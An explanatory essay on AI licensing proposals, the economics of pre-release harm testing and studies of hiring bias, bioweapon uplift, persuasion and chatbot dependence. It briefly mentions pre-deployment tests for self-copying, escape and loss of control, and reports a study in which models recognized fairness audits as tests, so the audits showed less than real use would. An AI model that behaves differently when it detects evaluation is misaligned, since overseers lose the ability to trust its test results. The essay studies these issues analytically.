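# Does licensing AI developers lead them to research harms before release?

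## What is a license for AI developers, and who has proposed one?

A license is permission from a public authority to do something that the law otherwise forbids. Banks need one to take deposits, and power companies need one to run a nuclear reactor. If AI developers needed a license, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could not build, or could not release, certain AI systems until a regulator had accepted the evidence about the risks. Most proposals cover frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Some also cover narrower software, such as programs that recognize faces or screen job applicants.

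As of early December 2026, no US statute requires such a license, though bills before Congress would let the government block a dangerous model. In practice, federal officials have been deciding when developers can release some models, which is called de facto licensing.

One argument for a license is that developers would have to research societal harms before release if release depended on the evidence. A developer already learns before release how well its model writes code, because customers pay for that. It may know far less about harms that fall on groups, institutions or the public and not only on the buyer, such as discrimination, voter manipulation, lost jobs and help with building weapons. Some of these harms can appear within weeks of release, and others build up over months or years of wide use.

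### How a license differs from other rules

Governments can impose milder rules than a license, and the case for a license rests on what those rules don't require. Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot that may shift its users' political opinions. A registration rule requires the company to tell an agency that the model exists and who made it. The agency then knows whom to contact, but the company doesn't have to measure whether the chatbot shifts opinions.

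A disclosure rule requires a company to disclose what it knows. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Andrew Tutt, a lawyer at the US Department of Justice, describes a spectrum of such rules that he borrowed from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale. At one end, a few outside experts see a cursory account and everyone else waits for years; at the other, the public gets a thorough account at once. Even a thorough account covers only what the company has found out, so a company that never studied persuasion can truthfully report that it has no findings. An audit goes further because an outsider checks the company against a standard, but if the standard omits persuasion, the auditor has no reason to look for it.

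Liability applies after harm occurs. People who are harmed can sue the company, and the prospect of paying them should make it careful beforehand. One advantage over rules written in advance is that plaintiffs can sue over harms no regulator thought of. Tutt doubted that liability would do much to control AI. If a hiring program rejects too many women, the cause may be a programmer's error, skewed training data, discrimination in society at large or chance, and he thought a court might find it nearly impossible to tell which. He also expected courts and markets to respond too slowly to harms that are slight in each case but severe over time.

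Law professors Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale add that companies treat small fines as a cost of doing business. A late ban can also cause harm. Their 2023 paper, *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, gives the example of Italy, whose data protection authority banned the companion chatbot Replika in early 2023, after many users had come to depend on it. They think the ban was right, but they blame its timing for the distress it caused.

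A license can also let a regulator refuse permission. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, use the term "approval regulation" for a rule under which the regulator requires a firm to run tests before it takes some further step, then decides from the results whether the firm may take it. The testing requirement and the power to refuse can each exist alone. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required some developers to report test results to the government, but release did not depend on the results. A city that caps the number of taxis controls entry without gaining any information about the taxis. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess, before sale, whether the systems meet set standards. Carpenter and Ezell also count this as a control on entry, not as approval regulation.

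Their model case is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A drug company tests a new molecule on animals, then on healthy people for basic toxicity (Phase I), then on patients for safety and efficacy (Phases II and III). The company then sends the FDA a large dossier and may not sell the drug until the agency approves it. The agency often orders more trials after approval.

A regulator could instead license a company because it employs a safety team and keeps good records, without ruling on any particular model. That would give the company a reason to have a testing program, but less reason to care about what the testing finds.

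### Company, training run, release or use

Lawmakers can attach the permission to several different things, and their choice settles what evidence the regulator can ask for.

Regulators who license the company, as they do with banks, look at evidence about its staff, procedures and security. If they license the training run, the months of computing that produce a model, they must rely on forecasts and precautions because there is no finished model to test yet. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless gives reasons for starting that early. Thieves can steal a model before its release, and a company may use it internally, or test it on hired workers, long before the public sees it. The paper cites two precedents. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone flies them, and US laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register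 and submit to inspections.

Licensing a model's release most resembles drug approval. The model exists and outsiders can test what it can do, but there is no record yet of what happens when a hundred million people use it. Licensing a model's use raises the most specific questions, because a regulator can, for example, check a hiring program against employment law. But some harms come from one general model being used in thousands of places, and reviewing any single use would not reveal them.

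### The proposals

The idea predates ChatGPT. In *An FDA for Algorithms*, a blog essay that preceded his article of the same name, Tutt (2016) proposed a federal agency that could keep the most complex and dangerous algorithms off the market until trials had proved them safe and effective. Most software would have been exempt. In the longer article, he sorted algorithms into five types, from fully predictable programs to self-improving ones, and reserved scrutiny for the opaque and dangerous ones.

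He also offered sample standards for the research a license might demand. The developer of a program that screens job applicants would have to show, with 95% confidence, that the program's favored candidates did not underrepresent any legally protected group by more than 20%. The maker of a self-driving car would have to show, with the same confidence, that the car would have fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. The agency would plan the studies with the applicant and judge the results itself, and it could approve a car for highways only. Even a fleet with no fatal accidents would need to cover about 265 million miles to meet the driving standard, and it is not obvious how a company could do that before release.

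Malgieri and Pasquale would put the burden of proof on developers. In *From Transparency to Justification* (2022), they proposed presuming high-risk models unlawful until their developers justified them. Their 2023 article would require a developer to demonstrate that a system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable, and that it does not manipulate people. A public authority would rule on the developer's written justification, and the public would see at least a summary. They concede that this may not seem workable with AI already in use at companies of every size, so they would begin with the largest companies' most troubling practices. They might start with systems that already affect more than a million people, which would therefore be licensed after their release.

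Licensing reached a wide audience on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for it. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, records his three-part plan. A new agency would license any effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the license. Models would have to pass specific tests before deployment, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Independent experts would audit the results. When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him on which capabilities should trigger the requirement, Altman first asked to answer later in writing, then named the ability to manipulate people's behavior or beliefs and the ability to help create new biological agents. He told another senator that he wanted the license for the far more powerful systems he expected, not for what models could do at the time. Altman also expected a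 significant impact on jobs, which Senator Richard Blumenthal called his biggest nightmare, but he looked mostly to government to soften it and proposed no test for it.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, testified beside Altman and asked for something closer to the FDA. A developer would make a safety case explaining why a system's benefits outweigh its harms, and outside experts with scientific qualifications would decide whether the case was sufficient. Marcus wanted this review before any system reached about 100 million people, and he wanted an agency to keep monitoring the system afterwards, with the power to recall it. He also listed more risks than Altman did, including political manipulation, bad medical advice and false accusations against real people. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with licensing and wanted to regulate particular uses of AI, requiring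 companies to assess the impact of the riskiest ones and test for bias. When Senator Lindsey Graham pressed her for a yes or no on licenses, she conceded that some tools might need one.

The Understanding AI newsletter article *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* judged that Altman's plan was not ready. Altman's own enthusiasm also faded. Fortune (2025) reported that when he returned to the Senate two years later, he warned against rules that would slow down American AI.

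In a paper published that July, Anderljung and colleagues treated a license as one option among several. They wanted developers to assess whether a model could help a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, produce disinformation tailored to each reader, mount catastrophic cyberattacks or evade human control. External experts would scrutinize the assessment, and a government authority would license developers who met the safety standards. They left bias and job loss off this list because they meant their regime to sit alongside other rules for the harms of existing systems. They thought that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers more than the risk justified. Some of the co-authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and in a summary of the paper Anderljung, Schuett and Trager say it is healthy to be suspicious of the proposal for that reason.

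In September 2023 Senator Blumenthal and his Republican colleague Josh Hawley proposed a license in a legislative framework. The text from Blumenthal's office covers developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models used in high-risk situations, such as face recognition. These developers would register with an independent oversight body, and their licenses would require them to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. According to WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023), the tests would look for potential harm.

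The framework does not specify which harms developers must test for or what counts as passing. As worded, it requires a developer to have a testing program to keep its license, but does not specify whether the developer would lose its license over a bad result. The oversight body could audit applicants, and its staff would work under strict conflict-of-interest rules. It would also monitor the effects of AI on employment, so the government would study job loss instead of the companies. Anna Lenhart, who had led an AI ethics initiative at IBM, liked the framework but told WIRED that she could not see how one body would gather enough expertise for everything from self-driving cars to housing.

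Two advocacy groups, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, then asked for more in *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, a letter to congressional leaders from the autumn of 2023. It proposes a tiered license, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. Independent evaluators would examine bias, discrimination and behavioral manipulation, as well as loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. A federal body would reject any advanced system unless its developer showed that it was ethical, fair, safe and reliable and that its benefits outweighed its risks. This is the broadest demand for research in the early debate, but the list of things to evaluate leaves out labor displacement, which the letter's opening lines describe as a harm.

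In December 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published the most detailed comparison with the FDA, after interviewing 20 experts. *Safe before sale* (2023) recommends requiring approval before a general-purpose model reaches the market and a second approval for critical uses. Third parties would audit the model, and the regulator would examine the critical safety evidence directly instead of relying on the developer's account of it. The harms considered range from dangerous misinformation and cybercrime to whole industries depending on a single model. The institute saw a difficulty with the comparison. The FDA mostly judges a product in a narrow setting, but a general-purpose model has no such setting, so some of the research would have to wait until after release.

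Interest in the FDA model continued into 2024, when the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) described growing calls for scrutiny before sale. Carpenter and Ezell were more skeptical, doubting that regulators could define the product or put probabilities on its harms, the way they do with drugs. When Hawley and Blumenthal returned with a bill in 2025, the veto was explicit and the range of harms was narrower. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that the bill would forbid deployment until a model met safety criteria under an Energy Department program. The tests that MacKenzie describes in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* concern weaponization and loss of control, and the risks he lists no longer include discrimination.

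### Three separate claims

At the 2023 hearing, Graham proposed an agency that could issue a license and take it away, and asked whether that wouldn't be an incentive to do things right. His question combines three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that licensing leads developers to study harms they would otherwise have left alone. Testing this claim requires a comparison with the research developers do voluntarily. Altman told the senators that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before release, when no law required it. Test reports from licensed companies would therefore prove little unless the companies would not have run those tests without a license.

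Even if licensing leads companies to research harms, the research may not change what they release. A regulator may read a study of manipulation and approve the model unchanged. But a company may also find something alarming and fix the model before applying, in which case the license has worked without any recorded refusal. Releases can also change without research, if a company drops a product because the application costs too much.

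Even where the research is real and the product is safer, the public may be no better off, because the delay may keep a useful model from people who need it or the expense may leave the market to a few large firms. Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval regulation gives firms an incentive to test more than they otherwise would, but they decline to say whether it is efficient, even for drugs.

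## Why would a license make developers study harms they would otherwise ignore?

A company pays for research when the answer might change what it does. A developer can therefore have a sound commercial reason not to study a serious harm, as an example with invented numbers shows.

A new model would be worth 100 to its developer, and 100 to society before counting any harm. It has a 20% chance of doing 400 of harm to other people, of which the developer would have to pay for 10%, or 40. A test for the harm costs 5.

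If the developer releases the model untested, it can expect to earn 92, which is 100 minus a 20% chance of paying 40. If it buys a perfect test first, it will release the model whatever the result, because even after a bad result it still earns 60 once it has paid its share of the harm. Buying the test therefore only lowers its expected earnings to 87, so it doesn't test. It would gain nothing from testing even if the test were free.

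Society does much worse. The untested release is worth only 20 on average, counting both the developer's earnings and everyone's losses. If the developer tested the model and withheld a harmful one, the average would be 75.

### Making developers pay for the harm

One remedy is to make the developer pay for more of the harm. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) studies when this gives companies enough reason to investigate, and *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarizes the results. Strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm whether or not it was careless, leads the company to learn as much about its risks as society would want, because a company that bears the whole harm gains as much from a warning as society does. Under a negligence rule, only careless companies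 pay, and the result depends on details such as whether courts treat a failure to investigate as careless.

In the example, the developer does better by testing once it bears more than about 31% of the harm. If it tests, and withholds the model if it is harmful, it expects to earn 75, which is an 80% chance of earning 100, minus 5 for the test. If it doesn't test, it expects to earn 100 minus 80 times its share of the harm. At a share of 28%, the developer would withhold a model it knew to be harmful, since it would owe 112 on a product worth 100, but it wouldn't pay 5 for the test.

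If the developer expects to lose more than 125 in total from damages and lost customers when the harm occurs, it will test.

Companies often pay for much less of the harm than this. Wendy Wagner, a law professor, objects that Shavell's result relies on victims having evidence from a source other than the company. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), she looks at chemicals that may cause cancer or other illnesses decades after exposure. To win in court, a victim must show that the chemical more likely than not caused the illness, which takes scientific studies. The manufacturer is in the best position to run those studies but has the least desire to. If it runs none, victims usually have no case against it, which Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance."

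She pairs it with a "penalty for knowledge." A company that studies its product and finds a hazard creates evidence for people who will sue it. Some courts excuse a company whose research was state of the art when it sold the product, but others don't, and plaintiffs can often choose where to sue. If a court decides that the research fell slightly short, the company loses its defense and its findings count against it. In the example, suppose a bad test result on file would raise the developer's share of the harm from 10% to 20%. A developer that tests then expects to earn 79. It loses 13 because of what it knows, compared with the 5 it spent on the test.

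Wagner argues that markets don't correct the problem. Customers assume that products are safe, and they rarely connect an illness with something they used twenty years earlier. Rivals that sell the same chemical can use a company's safety research without paying for it. The manager who skipped a study may have changed jobs before anyone falls ill, and in a large company each department may assume that another one did the tests. Wagner cites one estimate that about 80% of unregulated chemicals on the market had no toxicity data. She distinguishes this "preventable" ignorance, which lasts only because nobody has paid for reasonable tests, from questions that science can't yet answer. A license could reduce only the preventable kind.

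Wagner limits her argument to harms that are slow to appear and have many possible causes. When a product injures someone at once, the victim can usually prove what caused the injury. The same is probably true of AI. A person whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime can save the output and show it to a court. A worker whose wages have stagnated for five years, or a voter whose opinions have drifted, has no such evidence. Liability therefore gives developers more reason to study short-term harms to identifiable people than long-term harms to the public, so a license could add more incentive to study the long-term harms.

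Insurance further weakens liability as a reason to study harms. Bajtelsmit and Thistle consider risk-averse companies that can insure against lawsuits. A company that investigates may discover that its activity is the more dangerous kind, and it will then face higher costs. A company that doesn't investigate avoids that risk and can insure at a rate based on the average danger, so some companies are better off not investigating. Bajtelsmit and Thistle note that their analysis doesn't extend to non-monetary penalties, because companies can't insure against them. A regulator's refusal to allow a product onto the market is one such penalty.

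### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

A government could instead order developers to publish whatever they find. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) showed that such an order can have the opposite of its intended effect.

Imagine a product that is equally likely to be worth 60, 80 or 100 to buyers, and that only the seller can test. If disclosure is voluntary, a seller with a result of 100 will publish it. Buyers will then assume that a silent seller has a 60 or an 80, so a seller with an 80 will publish too, and buyers will take silence to mean a 60. They can't tell a seller that truthfully says it never ran a test from one that is hiding a bad result, so the seller tests the product and publishes the result to avoid suspicion.

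If the law requires sellers to publish all their results, and sellers obey, buyers can infer that a silent seller has not run the test. They will pay the average value of 80, and the seller saves the cost of the test. In Matthews and Postlewaite's model, sellers decline to test only when disclosure is mandatory.

The model concerns qualities that buyers care about. But many buyers would pay just as much for a chatbot that harms other people, so the seller would have little reason to test for that harm under either rule.

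Wagner found a similar trap in US chemical law as it stood in 1997. Companies had to report evidence of hazards, but for most chemicals they didn't have to look for any. A company that reported a bad result could expect the government to demand more tests or start long proceedings over restrictions, while one that reported no knowledge of any hazard would probably escape attention. Wagner (2004) argues that such laws reinforce companies' natural inclination to keep quiet about harm, and that when the stakes are high, companies also spend money on discrediting public research. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, Wagner (2024) says that many corporations have postponed or reduced their legal responsibility by controlling the research on their products.

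### What the power to refuse adds

Under a license, a developer that stays ignorant of its model's harms can no longer release the model. Suppose that, in the example, a regulator lets the developer release its model only if it passes the test. Let d be the probability that the test detects a harmful model, so d is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one.

The developer earns 100 from a safe model, 60 from a harmful model that passes the test and nothing from a harmful model that fails it. If the test catches a harmful model with probability d, the developer expects to earn 87 − 12d after paying for the test. With a perfect test, it still expects to earn 75, so it applies for a license and studies a harm that it would otherwise have ignored.

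Society gains 100 from a safe model and has a net loss of 300 from a harmful one that is released. Let d be the share of harmful models that the test catches, and D the loss from delay while the regulator decides. Society's expected gain is 15 + 60d − D with a license and 20 without one, so the license is better for society only if d is greater than (5 + D)/60. With no delay, the test only has to catch more than about 8% of harmful models. If the loss from delay is 30, it has to catch more than about 58%.

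| Rule | Developer expects | Society expects |
|---|---|---|
| No license and no test | 92 | 20 |
| Compulsory test, but no power to refuse release | 87 | 15 |
| License, test catches half of harmful models, no delay | 81 | 45 |
| License, test catches half of harmful models, delay costs 30 | 81 at most | 15 |
| License, perfect test, no delay | 75 | 75 |

In this example, a compulsory test does society no good unless the regulator can refuse release, because the developer pays 5 for a result and releases the model anyway. In practice, customers or lawmakers might act on a published result, but the developer would have less at stake than under a license.

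In more general models, too, companies run tests to satisfy a regulator that can refuse approval. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) describes a company that knows more about its product than the regulator does. The company can apply for approval, give up, or run up to two experiments whose results both sides see. The regulator has a higher standard than the company, and even a promising product needs at least one successful experiment to meet it.

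For an example that fits the paper's conditions, suppose a company's private knowledge is equivalent to five past trials, with two successes if the product is promising and one if it is weak. The regulator wants an expected success rate of at least 42%. One new success brings the promising product to three out of six, or 50%. The weak product needs two new successes, which bring it to three out of seven, or 43%. The regulator can't tell which kind of product it is reviewing, but the need for experiments deters companies from submitting the worst products. Companies with the best private information and early results tend to apply soonest.

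Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval regulation leads to more testing, likewise assuming that the regulator probably demands stronger evidence than the company would on its own. That assumption may not hold for every harm. If a developer already refuses to release models that give detailed help with building weapons, and tests for this as strictly as a regulator would, a license would add paperwork but little research.

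Carpenter and Ezell also point out that companies face the same regulator repeatedly. A drug company makes more money from its newest products than from its older ones, so even a rich company depends on future approvals. A good reputation with the regulator makes approval more likely and faster. AI developers replace their models much more often than drug companies replace their drugs, so their incentive to protect that reputation could be strong. If the regulator caught a developer hiding a bad result, the developer could face more suspicion and longer waits for every later model.

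But a stricter regulator doesn't always get more research. In *Research and the Approval Process* (2019), Henry and Ottaviani model a company that pays for an ongoing study whose results everyone sees as they arrive. The company stops when the evidence is good enough to win approval, or so bad that more research no longer seems worth the cost.

How much evidence is needed to justify approval depends on the stakes. In the earlier example, approving a safe model brings society 100 and approving a harmful one loses 300, so approval breaks even when the model has a 75% chance of being safe. If the company can make a single take-it-or-leave-it request, it stops its research as soon as the evidence reaches that point. A regulator that can send the company back for more evidence will demand a higher standard, since it benefits from the research while the company pays. But a higher standard is harder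 to reach, so the company gives up sooner after bad results. Henry and Ottaviani conclude that a regulator that can commit to a standard in advance should choose a somewhat more lenient one, because the company will then keep studying for longer.

The paper also finds that if research is free and delay does no damage, a regulator that commits to a standard makes no mistakes, while companies left in control release too many harmful products. But if research is expensive enough or delay does enough damage, society can be better off leaving companies in control, because the regulator sets too high a standard and companies abandon good products too early.

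That comparison may understate the value of a license for societal harms. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, even a company that has control must persuade someone, such as a doctor who could decline to prescribe a new drug. People who would suffer from a disinformation campaign or an engineered disease can't refuse someone else's use of a chatbot. Without a regulator, the developer may not have to persuade anyone that those risks are low.

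### Repairs, reputation and rivals

The worked example leaves out some reasons why developers test without a license, most importantly that they can often repair a harmful model instead of withholding it. Suppose a repair costs 10. An unlicensed developer that discovers the harm would rather pay 10 for the repair than 40 in damages. With a perfect test, it expects to earn 93, compared with 92 without testing, so it tests voluntarily. It would not test if the repair cost more than 15.

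A license should therefore lead to little extra research on harms that are cheap to fix, and more on harms whose repair would make the product less useful or less profitable. For example, a developer might worry that the warm manner that keeps people using its chatbot also makes some of them dependent on it. If it investigated and confirmed this, it would have to choose between its users' welfare and its revenue.

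Reputation is another reason to test, but it has some of the same weaknesses as liability. It works only if customers notice the harm and connect it with the right company. Reputation can even discourage research, because a developer that publishes a study of its chatbot's bad effects may look worse than a rival that never ran one.

Competition makes voluntary testing harder. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes approving frontier models roughly as US regulators approve types of aircraft, attributes skimping on safety to intense competition. A developer that delays a release by two months to study a harm may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. A license would impose a similar wait on every company it covers, so a careful developer would no longer fall behind the others by testing, though it could still fall behind companies the regulator can't reach.

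The example also assumes that the test never fails a safe model. If it failed one safe model in ten and developers then abandoned those models, society would lose another 8 on average.

### Passing the test without learning much

Under the license in the example, the developer's expected earnings fall as the test gets better. The developer expects to earn 12 less with a perfect test than with a useless one, while society gains 60. A developer that can influence the choice of test will therefore prefer a weak one.

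Economic theory also predicts that companies will aim for the minimum. In Carpenter and Ting's model, approved products are often of exactly the lowest quality the regulator will accept, because the regulator can deter the worst applications but can't screen out products just below the standard. *Test Design* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) finds that when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. A developer in this position might show that its chatbot shifts opinions by less than the permitted amount and then stop, with no reason to find out which users are most easily swayed or how long the effect lasts. Raising the passing standard can help, according to *Test Design*, but Henry and Ottaviani's analysis suggests that too high a standard would lead some companies to give up.

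A related problem is that regulators reward the work they can see. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007) argue in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* that government agencies whose new rules need an overseer's consent put too much effort into work the overseer can observe and too little into work it can't. AI developers aren't government agencies, but they would face a similar temptation to fill an application with standard tests while neglecting the slower work of reading users' complaints and following up odd results.

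Developers could also choose whom or what to test. In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, a laboratory experiment, some participants played researchers who needed an evaluator's approval and could use private information to select a favorable sample. As theory predicted, they manipulated the selection to win approval, though the evaluators followed the theory less closely. A developer might similarly test a chatbot's persuasiveness on people with firm opinions.

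Repeating a test in private would be even simpler. Suppose a test catches a harmful model half the time and each attempt is independent. A developer that can run it three times and submit any pass cuts the chance of detection from one in two to one in eight. Each repeat costs the developer 5 and gives it an even chance of earning 60, so it has a strong incentive to try again. With no delay, society's gain from the license falls from 25 to about 2.

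Carpenter and Ting's model and Henry and Ottaviani's both assume that everyone sees every experiment, so developers cannot hide any. Carpenter and Ezell think the assumption is a fair simplification for drugs but doubt that it holds for AI. A regulator might see a developer's AI model but only some of its tests, or the original model but not a modified version. *Certified Safe* proposes a partial answer. While a model is still in training, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. They would agree on the tests before either knew the results, and the regulator would then have the experiments verified.

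A developer still has little reason to study a harm that isn't on the agreed list, and it may have even less reason than before. Suppose the developer in the example considers a perfect test for an unlisted harm, and would have to report a bad result to a regulator who would then block the model. The test would reduce its expected earnings by 17, compared with 5 without a licensing requirement, because the developer now also risks losing a product it could otherwise have sold. A license may therefore lead to more research on the harms a regulator names and less on the ones it hasn't thought of. A regulator could reduce this effect by treating voluntary findings leniently, for instance by asking the developer to fix the model instead of blocking it.

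### Testing and delay in economic models of AI

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) model AI regulation in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* and find that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing is enough to produce the best outcome for society. When tests are cheap, compulsory testing combined with liability comes close to that outcome, even if developers can't pay for all the harm they cause.

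The worked example suggests one reason licensing and liability could support each other. When a harmful model passes the test, a licensed developer makes money if it pays for less than 25% of the harm and loses money if it pays for more. A developer that would lose money wants the test to catch harmful models. Liability could therefore correct the developer's preference for weak tests, at least for harms that victims can prove.

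In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman model how quickly companies should adopt a technology whose dangers society learns about over time. They find that companies should adopt it slowly at first and faster later. In their model, companies that don't bear all of the damage adopt it too quickly. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the benefits, companies should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly. Waiting has a value here that the worked example leaves out, because society learns about the dangers in the meantime.

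In *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Joshua Gans (2024) finds that this conclusion depends on how regulators learn. If they learn mostly by watching people use AI, a delay postpones the learning as well as the harm. Faster adoption is then generally better, particularly if society can reverse it.

His argument matters most for harms that build up slowly with wide use. If a pre-release test can't detect such a harm at all, the license in the example leaves society with 15 minus the cost of delay, which is less than the 20 it would have had without the license. A regulator might do better to approve release to a limited number of users and require the developer to study them before expanding access.

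## Which harms to society can be studied before release?

A regulator can make a developer wait for evidence, but this is useful only if someone can produce the evidence before release. A developer can look for harms in the model's answers using only the model and a large set of test questions. To study harms that depend on what people do with those answers, the developer has to recruit people and watch them, which takes weeks or months. Some harms appear only once millions of people have changed how they work or whom they talk to.

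### Tests of the model alone

Hiring discrimination is one of the easier harms to test for. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) showed each of 14 language models 24,024 pairs of fictitious job applicants. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The model answered yes or no to whether each applicant should get a phone interview for a real job opening.

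The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, chose applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than applicants with Black names. An earlier field experiment had found a gap of 1.6 points at large US companies. None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favored White names, and seven clearly favored Black names, by 0.61 to 3.01 points. The test takes about 48,000 one-word answers per model, so a developer could run it before release and repeat it after every change. A regulator could use it to check hiring programs against a standard like the one Tutt proposed.

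A good result on a fairness test doesn't guarantee that a model will treat people fairly in use. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. But the models often recognized the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed them the same application under four names, the models ranked all four equally every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases.

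The models also gave equal ranks to applicants who differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference. But the ties make the obvious version of the test uninformative. When the researchers disguised the test by mixing stronger and weaker applications, the models' responses identified it unprompted as a fairness test only 2% of the time. In those disguised rankings, being listed first helped an applicant at least as much as any demographic difference. Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that an audit certifies only the interface and wording it tests. Rewording the instructions made no measurable difference in their own hiring test, but their audit would not cover a different screening system that an employer built around the same model.

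### Trials with people

It is harder to test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, because the danger depends on what that person can do with the model's advice. Frontier models already outperform experts on some written tests of laboratory biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether the models' knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory.

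Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The tasks stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to work with the internet alone. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

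Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and the group tended to get further through each task. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with either a modest benefit or none.

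The trial was too small to settle the question. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group to finish. At the rate they saw, a standard calculation suggests that a trial would need about 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. The results were also soon dated, since OpenAI released GPT-5 two weeks before the trial ended and the paper appeared six months later. A regulator that demanded such a trial for every model would add months to each release. One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, so AI companies were already paying for some of this research without a licensing requirement.

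Studying persuasion also requires human participants, and the result depends heavily on the choice of experiment. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated a policy statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI moved their ratings 4.6 points further than a group of elite debaters that included four world champions. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, which suggests that its advantage came from making more claims. Participants were poor at noticing which claims were false.

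The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A regulator would have had to delay the model's release for most of a year to learn how long the effect lasted.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied persuasion by a chatbot that people were using for their own purposes. They built a chatbot service, gave registered voters from three US states four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of two chatbots for eight weeks. One quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered an opening. The other was an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of its users had a single, openly persuasive conversation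 about the same policy.

The open conversation shifted support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted it by 1 point, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. A more sensitive measure based on three questions detected a slight effect. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added features that encouraged talk about the economy, but 40% of the group never encountered the subject. Those who did shifted much less than people in the open conversation, perhaps because a passing mention is weaker than a sustained argument.

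These results are compatible with those of Hackenburg and colleagues because the two teams studied different dangers. A political campaign that draws voters into long text conversations might achieve effects close to the larger ones. A developer that secretly biases its own chatbot would probably achieve much less, at least with instructions as restrained as these. Velez and colleagues recommend measuring both how often people encounter persuasion in ordinary use and how well it works when they do. They also point out that covert persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's writing, so outside auditors could look for it by sending the same prompts repeatedly. That test needs no human participants, but it has to continue after release because a developer can change the instructions at any time.

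Emotional reliance on chatbots develops more slowly. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week randomized trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers measured loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use. According to a summary in *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), dependence varied with the type of conversation and with whether people used text or voice. People who trusted the chatbot or felt drawn to it at the start tended to become more dependent.

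A comparison group can change how alarming findings about dependence on AI look. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. Testing only companion apps could also miss some cases of dependence, since *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that it can develop from routine use of general chatbots.

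### Harms that appear only after wide use

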